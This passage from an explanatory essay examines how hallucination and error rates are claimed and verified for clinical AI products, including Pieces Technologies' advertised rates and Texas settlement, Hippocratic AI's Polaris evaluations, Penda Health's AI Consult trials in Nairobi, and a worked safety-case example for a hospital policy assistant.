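A buyer could not tell from the two announcements whether the error rate had fallen or someone had misread the earlier number. The company may have improved its product that fast, and its chief executive said in August that the error rate was "improving rapidly". But the August announcement's opening summary also gave the rate as "<.001", which is 0.1% written as a fraction, and the November figure has the same digits with a percent sign added.

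The November figure probably covered only some of the two million summaries, perhaps those from a shorter period. If it had covered all of them, they would have contained fewer than 20 severe hallucinations in total, and in August the company could have advertised a rate fifty times lower than it did.

The claim also changed as others repeated it. D Magazine left out the word "severe" and reported that just 0.1% of the summaries had errors. By the time of the settlement, the company was advertising a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

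The other evidence Pieces offered did not measure hallucinations. A hospital executive praised the low percentage of summaries that clinicians had edited, but that percentage leaves out errors the clinicians did not notice. Pieces Technologies' *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024) reports that the software predicted imminent discharges with 73.7% "adjusted" success, against 20.5% for the hospital's manual process, but gives no error rate for the summaries. The company's contracts also guaranteed low rates of severe hallucination, and these guarantees may compensate a hospital for the errors that someone finds.

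### The settlement with Texas

Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the agreement on 18 September 2024 in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. His office said the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products, which at least four major Texas hospitals were using.

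Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reproduced a statement in which Pieces objected that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and deals only with how it reported hallucination rates. The company also said that it had spent several years building its own scale for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry had no common one.

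Without a common scale, the company can fairly say that it broke no standard, but it had more reason to define "severe" because hospitals could not look the term up. The state's allegation is equally hard to check. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation had included an interview and extensive written documentation, but the Attorney General's office did not answer the publication's questions about its methods.

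Texas may not have needed to show that the figure misled any hospital. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that the state reads its deceptive-practices law as covering false statements that no consumer relied on. The agreement itself is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which under the Texas Business and Commerce Code is a written promise that needs a court's approval. Pieces paid no penalty, but it agreed to several duties:

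- If it advertises an accuracy metric, it must define the metric and disclose how it calculated it.
- It must tell current and future customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients, and about misuses that make errors or harm more likely.
- It must notify its directors and employees of the agreement and submit to compliance monitoring.

These duties last five years, although Pieces could ask the state to end them after one year. The company must explain a metric only if it advertises one, so it could avoid that duty by removing the number from its marketing. Its customers would then know as little about the product's error rate as customers of the legal publishers that keep their test data private.

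Hospitals kept buying the product. MetroHealth, a hospital system, chose Pieces in 2025. By then the software had written more than 6.7 million summaries. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces that September and said the software had produced over 10 million documents. In 10 million documents, the advertised rate would mean fewer than 100 with a severe hallucination, while the rate advertised in August 2023 would mean fewer than 10,000. There seems to be no newer rate with a published method.

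### The rule of three

Suppose that a hospital checks *n* summaries, chosen at random, and finds no severe errors. If each summary has probability *p* of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

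n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean checks, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A hospital that checks 1,000 summaries and finds nothing wrong can rule out rates above about 0.3%, which is still 300 times the rate Pieces advertised. The company's three published figures need very different amounts of checking:

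| Claim | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% (August 2023) | 3,000 |
| Below 0.001% (November 2023) | 300,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million (a goal announced in August 2023) | 3,000,000 |

Pieces could have supported its August claim with a few weeks of work by a small team of doctors. Supporting the November claim would take a hundred times as much work. Its software wrote only about a million summaries between the two announcements, so if the new figure described that period, reviewers would have had to check roughly a quarter to a third of them.

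Checking a summary is slow because the reviewer has to compare it with the patient's record. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that rate, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. A 100-word summary should take less time, especially if the reviewer looks only for severe errors, but at five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would still take more than 12 years.

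### Errors found and errors missed

The figure of 300,000 assumes that reviewers find nothing. Each error they do find raises the number of summaries they have to check before they can put the 95% upper bound at 1 in 100,000:

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 1,700,000 |

A good product can easily fail the shortest version of this test. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, 300,000 summaries would contain 1.5 severe errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be 22%. The vendor should therefore choose the sample size before it starts. If it checks in batches and stops as soon as the bound is low enough, it gives itself several chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

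Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch a fraction *s* of the severe ones, a clean result gives an upper bound of about

3/(n × s)

so reviewers who catch half of them need 600,000 clean summaries.

Doctors read only some of the summaries in Pieces's sample. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system selects summaries at random and a second, "adversarial" AI compares them with the medical records. If that AI flags a possible severe hallucination, a physician reviews and corrects the summary. This is a sensible way to save doctors' time, but no physician sees an error that the AI fails to flag. GPT-5 missed 22.5% of the hallucinations that Cho and colleagues planted in financial conversations. If the screening AI missed the same share and physicians missed none, the vendor would need about 387,000 clean summaries to support its published rate.

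To estimate *s*, a vendor could plant severe errors in a few hundred summaries and count how many its reviewers catch. This may overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch, because planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. Having doctors read a random sample of unflagged summaries avoids that problem but, as with guardrail filters, requires a very large sample when misses are rare.

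In its August announcement, the company credits "human-in-the-loop supervision" with helping to achieve the low rate, which leaves unclear whether errors were counted before or after the physician corrected them. A rate counted before correction describes what the software writes, while one counted after describes only the summaries that were checked, and the hospital's staff may be reading many that were not.

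### What "severe" leaves out

A vendor can also lower its rate by grading fewer errors as severe. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* recorded 19 hallucinations in summaries from a Japanese hospital and graded 10 as major, meaning they affected diagnosis or treatment. A stricter definition of "major" would have produced a lower count of major errors from the same summaries.

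If about half of Pieces' hallucinations were severe too, its advertised rate would imply that fewer than about 1 in 50,000 summaries contained a hallucination of any kind. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences that clinicians checked. At that rate, about 7% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

This does not refute the Pieces figure, because the sentences came from clinical notes written under 18 experimental set-ups, and a finished product may do far better. But a gap of several thousand times is hard to attribute to a better product alone. A narrow definition of "severe", or a check that missed many errors, could explain much of the gap.

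A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions, which occurred at a rate of 3.45% in the same experiments, more than twice that of hallucinations. Omissions were also the main concern in a recent hospital trial. Stanford University (2026) describes the trial, in which physicians could use or ignore AI-written summaries of a patient's stay and reported any inaccuracies, hallucinations or omissions. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), which appears to cover the same trial, says 100 summaries received detailed safety feedback. A hundred summaries are enough to reveal a common problem such as missing details, but even if none contained a particular kind of error, its rate could still be as high as 3%.

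Checking against the patient record would also miss mistakes in the record itself. In its August announcement, Pieces compared its rate favourably with studies that found serious factual errors in up to 10% of patient records.

### Which patients, and which version

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how far testing can support claims that software almost never fails. Their examples included aircraft systems that were allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They concluded that no existing method could validate such claims for complex software.

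One of their conditions is that the test inputs must statistically represent the inputs in real use. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's summaries concern intensive care patients and that 1 in 2,000 of these contains a severe error. The overall rate is then at least 5 in 100,000, even if every other summary is perfect. A test of 300,000 summaries would miss these errors if it left out intensive care.

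Even a representative sample gives an error rate only for the setting it came from. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Pieces was selling to general and children's hospitals, and its November announcement offered versions tailored to a single unit, specialty or physician. Each version could have its own error rate.

A hospital might save effort by checking every summary for a few selected patients. The August totals average about 14 summaries per patient, so 300,000 summaries would cover only about 21,600 people. If the software misreads a patient's record once, it may repeat the mistake every day until the patient goes home. The summaries are then not independent, and the rule of three gives an upper bound that is too low. Choosing summaries at random from all patients avoids this problem.

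A measured error rate may no longer hold after the software is updated. Littlewood and Strigini write that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. In the November announcement that gave the 0.001% rate, Pieces also said it had moved to Amazon's AI services and would use several LLMs, so the observed rate probably came at least partly from the older system. From then until September 2024, the software wrote about 340,000 summaries a month, so the company would have had to check nearly a month's output to establish the same rate again after an update.

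Littlewood and Strigini also give a reason to be surprised by a hundredfold improvement in three months. In test data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. The comparison is imperfect because a company that replaces its LLM with a better one can reduce many kinds of error at once.

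It may still be possible to prove a rate of 1 in 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers credit them with fixed limits on what can be proved, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had argued that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can afford to collect. By 2011, faster computers had made long tests cheaper, so doubts about whether the tests could detect a wrong output had become more important. The same applies to hospital summaries, because software can now produce hundreds of thousands of them far faster than doctors can check them. A vendor that cannot afford the checking can advertise a higher hallucination rate that it is able to support, and let hospitals decide whether that is good enough.

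### Legal duties to support a number

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims like this one before making them. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, and an advertiser that claims a particular level of proof must have at least that much. A company that advertised a rate in November 2023 therefore could not justify that advert with checks it carried out the following year.

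In April 2025 the FTC applied the standard to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found it 53% accurate. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims about such tools unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. Both cases ended in settlements that bind only the companies that signed them, but they show other vendors what the FTC is likely to ask for.

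Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no general maximum error rate and no minimum sample size. Providers must also document their tests for regulators, but a hospital may have to ask the vendor for that documentation.

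These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Software that summarises hospital records would fall under the later date only if its intended medical use made it a device that needs outside assessment. A summary tool sold only to help with paperwork might not have to declare its accuracy under Article 15.

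## Clinical systems tested by simulation and in clinics

An error rate for AI-written summaries, like the one Pieces advertised, does not measure the effect on patients. A doctor may catch a wrong statement, or may believe it and prescribe the wrong drug. Two other organisations tested clinical software in ways that come closer to measuring this effect. Hippocratic AI, whose AI agents phone patients, hired thousands of nurses and doctors to play the patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave an AI tool to half of its clinicians and compared their work with the other half's.

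### How Polaris works

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes Hippocratic AI's system as a "safety-focused" constellation of LLMs. A main model talks to the patient, while specialist models check subjects such as medication, lab results and diet. The system makes routine calls that do not involve diagnosis, for example to check on someone with heart failure.

Suppose a doctor has prescribed 40 mg of Lasix twice a day, and the patient mentions taking 80 mg this morning.

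1. Speech recognition software turns the patient's words into text.
2. The medication specialist compares the dose with the prescription and finds a mismatch.
3. Ordinary code turns that finding into an instruction and adds it to the main model's prompt.
4. The main model tells the patient the right dose and asks about the extra tablets.

When a reply depends on a specialist's finding, the main model waits for it. Other findings arrive after the reply and can affect only later ones. Another specialist checks for worrying symptoms and can have the call transferred to a human nurse.

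Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this redundancy makes the system safer because a specialist model can catch what the main model misses. This is plausible, since a model that only checks doses doesn't have to keep a conversation going, and the company can update it when a drug label changes. But the specialist has to detect the problem, and the main model has to follow its instruction. All the models also read the same transcript, so if the speech software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", they all check the wrong number.

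In 2024 the company tested the specialists' tasks separately. On questions about overdoses of over-the-counter drugs, Polaris answered 82% correctly and GPT-4 38%. On questions about prescribed doses, GPT-4 answered 97% correctly and Polaris 94%. GPT-4 is a different model from the one inside Polaris, so these results don't measure how much the specialists contributed.

### Nurses and doctors playing patients

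For the main test in 2024, more than 1,100 nurses and 130 doctors received a fictional patient's background, talked to Polaris by phone and filled in a survey. The company randomly chose 60 of the nurses to also have similar calls with human nurses. The nurses reported nothing incorrect in 96.9% of the Polaris calls and 81.2% of the calls with human nurses. They reported potentially harmful advice in 1.3% of the Polaris calls and 4.1% of the calls with human nurses. They knew they were rating an AI, which may have made their answers more or less favorable.

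In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025) reported a much larger test of several versions, in which 6,234 clinicians made 307,038 calls. They flagged anything that seemed wrong. The company's own nurses then reviewed each flag, and doctors decided the difficult cases. Reviewers graded wrong advice by the worst outcome it might cause: no harm, minor harm, severe harm or death.

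*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) added a newer version and compared the results with those for human clinicians.

| Version | Correct advice, 2025 report | Correct advice, 2026 paper | Potentially harmful advice, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% | 2.21% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 0.23% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 99.38% | 0.07% |
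| Polaris 4.0 | – | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| Human clinicians | – | 81.16% | 4.12% |

The trend is encouraging, and few vendors have done this much testing, but the individual figures are less reliable. The reported error rate for Polaris 1.0 more than doubled between the two publications. Elsewhere, the 2026 paper gives the final version an accuracy of 99.58% in the large test, with a confidence interval that implies roughly 64,000 calls. Even if none of those calls contained a severe error, the rule of three would only show that the severe error rate is probably below 1 in 21,000 calls.

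The comparison in the last row is the weakest. Hippocratic AI advertises Polaris 4 as safer than the average human clinician doing the same tasks, but the human figures are unchanged from the 2024 survey. Those figures are based on what nurses ticked after a call, whereas in the large test an error counted only if a caller flagged it and a reviewer agreed. If the human nurses' calls had gone through the same review, some of their supposed errors might have been ruled out too.

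Unlike testing in a clinic, simulation lets testers know the correct response in advance and repeat a call as often as they like without endangering anyone. For example, if a nurse playing a patient claims to have taken 100 mg of the antihistamine doxylamine, the testers already know that the system should treat this as an overdose. The company also told its callers to make the calls difficult, for instance by mispronouncing drug names or giving a blood sugar reading when asked for blood pressure.

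A nurse pretending to be a confused patient still knows which symptoms matter. A real patient may leave out chest pain because it seems unrelated, or agree with everything to get off the phone. The callers also had no tablets to take afterwards, so their calls could show that Polaris gave the right dose, but not that a patient understood it and took it.

### The system without its checking models

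The 2024 tests and the comparison of versions all used the complete system. The 2026 paper does contain a comparison with the main model alone:

| Errors in | GPT-4o | Main model alone | Whole constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medication | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Passing calls to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Recognising medical words | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

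This is close to an ablation and is the best evidence for the constellation design. If the columns are comparable, the other models catch about 99.7% of the main model's medication errors.

The error rates for the main model alone and for the constellation may not be comparable. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the clinical rates come from audits of live patient calls, but patients presumably talked to the whole constellation, and they don't explain in the table or the evaluation section how they tested the main model alone. The constellation's rates for labs, medication and escalation add up to about 0.1%, which matches the share of all connected calls that contained any error. These rates therefore look like shares of all calls, including those in which nobody mentioned a drug. The main model's 3.1% may be a share of medication questions only. If medication came up in one call out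 of ten, the constellation's comparable rate would be 0.1%, and the improvement would be thirtyfold instead of three-hundredfold.

The comparison also removes more than thirty models at once, so it cannot show which of them a hospital could do without. The main model had learned to work with the specialists' messages, so a model trained to work alone might have made fewer errors than the main model did without them.

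The row on medical words shows that the extra models did not improve speech recognition. The whole system did recover better from unclear answers, with an error rate of 2.0%, compared with 7.8% for the main model.

### Polaris on real calls

Mukherjee and colleagues report a safety score of 99.9% for Polaris over more than ten million calls with real patients. Many of those calls may have given Polaris little chance to err. When it phoned patients about normal mammogram results, it reached 5,019 people but completed the conversation with 2,734. A call that the patient ends after the greeting still counts as connected and free of medical error.

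The share of calls that needed a nurse, immediately or within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. This saves nurses' time if the other patients didn't need a nurse. To check, someone would have to review a random sample of the calls that Polaris handled alone. The company's software scores every call, but an LLM scorer can miss the same problems as the agent.

The most convincing figure from live use is the error rate in forms that Polaris filled in. Reviewers took a random 2.5% of live calls and rechecked every field of the forms. They corrected 0.12% of the fields in one period and 0.17% in another, and found at least one wrong field in about 0.5% of calls. The sample, method and unit are all clear, so this is a proper evidence claim, but it covers forms, not medical advice.

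Hippocratic AI's marketing does not clearly distinguish simulated calls from real ones. When the company announced Polaris 3.0, its chief executive, Munjal Shah, described the 307,038 calls as test calls, but the company's web page *Clinical Research* calls them "real patient calls". The company's *Built For Trust* now cites more than 725,000 test calls and claims that 200 million live interactions confirm the simulated results, a stronger claim than the published audits support. No one outside the company seems to have published an error rate. Reports from WellSpan, a health system that uses the agent, cover measures such as satisfaction and staffing, but high patient satisfaction does not show that the agent's answers were correct.

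### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the notes of clinical officers and does not interact with patients. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya and have three years of medical training and a year's internship. When an officer finishes a field in a patient's electronic record, the software sends the record to GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can reject the advice.

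Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest during a visit. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and said the child would otherwise have gone home.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested the tool in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025 (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda randomly assigned half of the officers in each clinic to use it. The software ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received.

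A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Korom and colleagues emphasize the relative reductions in errors. The approximate error rates below are calculated from those reductions and the published number of visits needed to prevent one error.

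| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

The first three columns cover March and April. The doctors found a treatment error in about half of the visits, even with the tool.

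### The same model with and without its users' attention

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The officers who had the tool were mostly not acting on it. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts.

Penda then began what it called active deployment, in which experienced colleagues coached the officers and managers showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

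GPT-4o was the underlying model throughout. A test that graded its advice on prepared cases could have given the same score in February and April, even though its effect on patients' care changed. This is the main reason to measure a system together with its users. Coaching may not account for all of the difference in errors between the two periods. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and cut the average response time to under three seconds, because advice had been arriving too late to use. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

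By the end, officers with the tool triggered a red alert on their first attempt in 35% of visits, down from 45%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. Their visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. A test of the model alone would not have detected the improvement or the longer visits.

### What the ratings could not settle

The doctors rated written records, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones, so ratings can improve without any improvement in care. For example, if an officer asks about allergies but notes the answer only because of an alert, the rating improves and the patient's care stays the same. The biggest gain was in history-taking, where this is most likely to happen. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors'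 ratings. They acknowledge that LLM raters may favour notes that another LLM has already checked.

The doctors also did not agree closely on whether a visit contained an error. Their kappa scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, far below the 0.77 of the graders in the legal research study. Random disagreement like this usually makes differences between groups look smaller, so it probably did not create the benefit, but it means the error rates are only approximate.

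Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others reported not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate medication, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

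Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three of the reports, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, such as avoiding a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much OpenAI's interest in the outcome could have affected the result, but a second study with a different funder was still useful.

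### The randomised trial

The trial began at Penda with Gates Foundation funding four days after the first study ended. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced the results on 26 June. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a diagnosis missed. Research assistants phoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported failures without knowing which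 group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

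This is consistent with the first study. Doctors in that study found treatment errors in about half of the visits, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The definitions differ, but most errors that doctors can find in a record evidently do not lead to a failure within two weeks. For example, a patient with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic has received the wrong treatment but will usually recover.

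The trial also found, in a review of 2,000 visits, that officers with the tool kept better records. Their odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The announcement's headline claim of "improved clinician decisions" is based on this evidence.

Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel examine 1,000 red alerts. The doctors rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the panel thought their response was justified in 28.4%. Reporting only the 91.8% as the tool's accuracy would hide how rarely officers followed the advice in full. The review did not cover visits in which the tool should have raised a red alert but did not.

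The trial may have missed a benefit for several reasons. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a smaller improvement. It added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the first study's gains came during active deployment. Officers in the same clinic could share what they learned. Some of the officers without the tool had probably used it for weeks in the earlier study and may have kept habits they learned from it.

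The researchers call the tool safe in the abstract, but warn in the discussion that the lack of a difference between the groups is not evidence of equal safety. No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool, but they estimated that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Which part did the work

Both Penda studies compared officers who had AI Consult with officers who did not. AI Consult includes GPT-4o, a prompt with Kenyan guidelines, alerts at certain moments and an interface that makes some alerts hard to ignore. In the first study, it also came with coaching. Random assignment supports the conclusion that these components together improved the records, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

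The LLM may deserve less credit than one would expect. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced rule-based reminders, without AI, alongside other efforts to improve care, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. Penda wanted something broader because the rules covered only some common conditions, but a simple reminder to record vital signs might still have produced part of the improvement in history-taking.

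This matters little to Penda, which has to decide whether to keep the whole tool. It matters more to a rural public clinic that wants to copy the alerts but can't afford the coaching or lacks reliable internet. Penda is a private urban network that already audits its clinicians, so there may have been less to improve there than elsewhere. It also matters if Penda replaces GPT-4o with another model, which AI Consult was designed to allow. A better model might give better advice, or it might raise so many extra alerts that officers stop reading them.

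Penda could find out by randomly assigning officers to different versions of the tool, such as the new or old model, or an LLM or fixed rules behind the same alerts. Hippocratic AI could adapt the method by randomly assigning patients to a call from Polaris or from a nurse, then checking which group took the right drugs at the right dose.

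## A safety case that joins design and evidence

Penda's first study found fewer errors in the records of visits, its trial found no clear change in how patients fared, and neither tested a different model. Anyone deciding whether to keep such a tool has to combine results like these and identify what is missing. Engineers in nuclear power, defence and transport do this with a safety case.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

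*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. With it, the regulator began to set goals instead of checking that operators complied with fixed rules, and each operator had to argue that its own design met those goals. Britain extended the method to offshore oil and railways after disasters in the late 1980s, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

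Lee and colleagues describe the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the facts to the claim. At a level crossing, the claim might be that the barriers are always down when a train passes. The argument is that the train's wheels connect the two rails electrically, which trips a circuit that lowers the barriers. The evidence includes tests of the circuit and records from similar crossings.

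A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, rust on a little-used line can insulate the wheels from the rails, so the circuit may not detect the train. Engineers can address this defeater by testing the circuit on rusty rails or adding a second kind of detector. If they can do neither, they have to narrow the claim to busy lines.

A safety case for an LLM product should include both design features and measured error rates. Retrieval, for example, is a reason to expect answers that follow the documents, but a measured error rate has to confirm that they do. The design feature still matters after the measurement because it is a reason to expect similar results on untested questions. Design can support a claim without a measured rate only where ordinary software enforces the claimed property, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

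Some safety engineers would give design more weight than this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They criticise AI developers for waiting until a model is ready for release to build a safety case, and for basing it on tests that failed to find a problem.

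The comparison with aircraft is a good reason to record design decisions and the risks they were meant to reduce, but it gives less reason to trust those decisions without measuring their effects. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a thicker wing spar will bear, but nobody can yet calculate how many wrong answers a better search will prevent. Lee and colleagues make the related point that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas traditional engineers build to a specification.

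### From "it has RAG and a filter" to a claim

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that uses the hospital's policies to answer ward staff's questions, such as how long to isolate a patient with norovirus or whom to call after a needle injury. The supplier argues that the assistant is safe because it has RAG and a filter. The filter is a second model that compares each draft answer with the retrieved passages and withholds the answer if it conflicts with them.

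Feakins and colleagues want risk management to come before the argument, so the hospital's team begins by listing the ways a wrong answer could hurt someone. A wrong answer about isolation could lead a nurse to end it a day early and spread an infection through the ward, while one about canteen hours would only annoy people. The team defines a harmful error as an answer that could harm a patient or member of staff if someone acts on it, and writes down 50 graded examples before testing. Hospitals that bought summaries from Pieces had no such definition of "severe".

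The team then writes a claim that a test could prove wrong:

*When ward staff ask about hospital policy, fewer than 1% of their questions lead to a harmful error, and staff act safely at least as often as they do with the present intranet search.*

The supplier's two features are reasons to expect this result. The team looks for ways the claim could be false even with both features present.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
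|---|---|
| The model ignores the documents, or the filter catches little | Ablation |
| The supplier tuned the product to its own test questions | Independent preregistered test |
| The policies do not contain the answer | Test with unanswerable questions |
| Staff ask different questions from the testers, or a policy is out of date | Sampled human review in use |
| Staff misread a correct answer or believe a wrong one | Comparison trial |
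| A rare, serious error escapes every sample | Incident reports |
| The supplier replaces the model | Re-test after each update |

### Testing the assistant

The results in this example are invented, but each has a counterpart in the published studies.

For the ablation, the team asks three versions of the assistant 500 questions that can be answered from the policies. The team cannot test the filter without the search, because the filter needs passages to compare with the draft.

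| Version | Harmful errors | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95 (19.0%) | 0 |
| Model and search | 12 (2.4%) | 0 |
| Model, search and filter | 9 (1.8%) | 31 (6.2%) |

The search does what the supplier promised. The filter stops three of the 12 harmful errors and withholds 31 correct answers. With so few harmful errors to catch, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The supplier gave the two features equal emphasis, but so far only the search has much evidence to support it.

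The full product also misses the 1% target. In six of its nine remaining errors, the model misread tables of infusion rates, so the team narrows the claim to exclude questions about drug doses. Staff who ask about doses will get a link to the policy instead of an answer. A classifier has to recognise these questions, and the possibility that it misses some is a new defeater.

The team changed the claim after seeing the results, so it needs new questions. Staff at another hospital write 1,000, including some disguised dose questions, and register the questions and grading rules before anyone runs the test. The system makes four harmful errors (0.4%), one of them on a dose question that the classifier missed. The 95% upper bound on the harmful error rate is about 0.9%.

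That would support the claim if the policies covered every question, but the intranet's search logs suggest that they miss about a tenth. The team therefore writes 200 questions on subjects that no policy covers, or whose policy it has temporarily removed from the index. The assistant answers 24 instead of declining, and 8 of those answers (4% of the 200) are harmful errors. In one, it gives a common isolation period for norovirus, which it must have learned in training, but this hospital requires a longer one.

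If a tenth of real questions are of this kind, the expected rate of harmful errors is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.76%

A tenth of the questions would produce more than half of the harmful errors. The estimate is below 1%, but both rates are too uncertain for the team to rule out a figure above 1%. The team asks the supplier to make the assistant decline more readily, and checks that it doesn't start declining questions it could answer, which Trust-Align 3B did in the *Minecraft* test.

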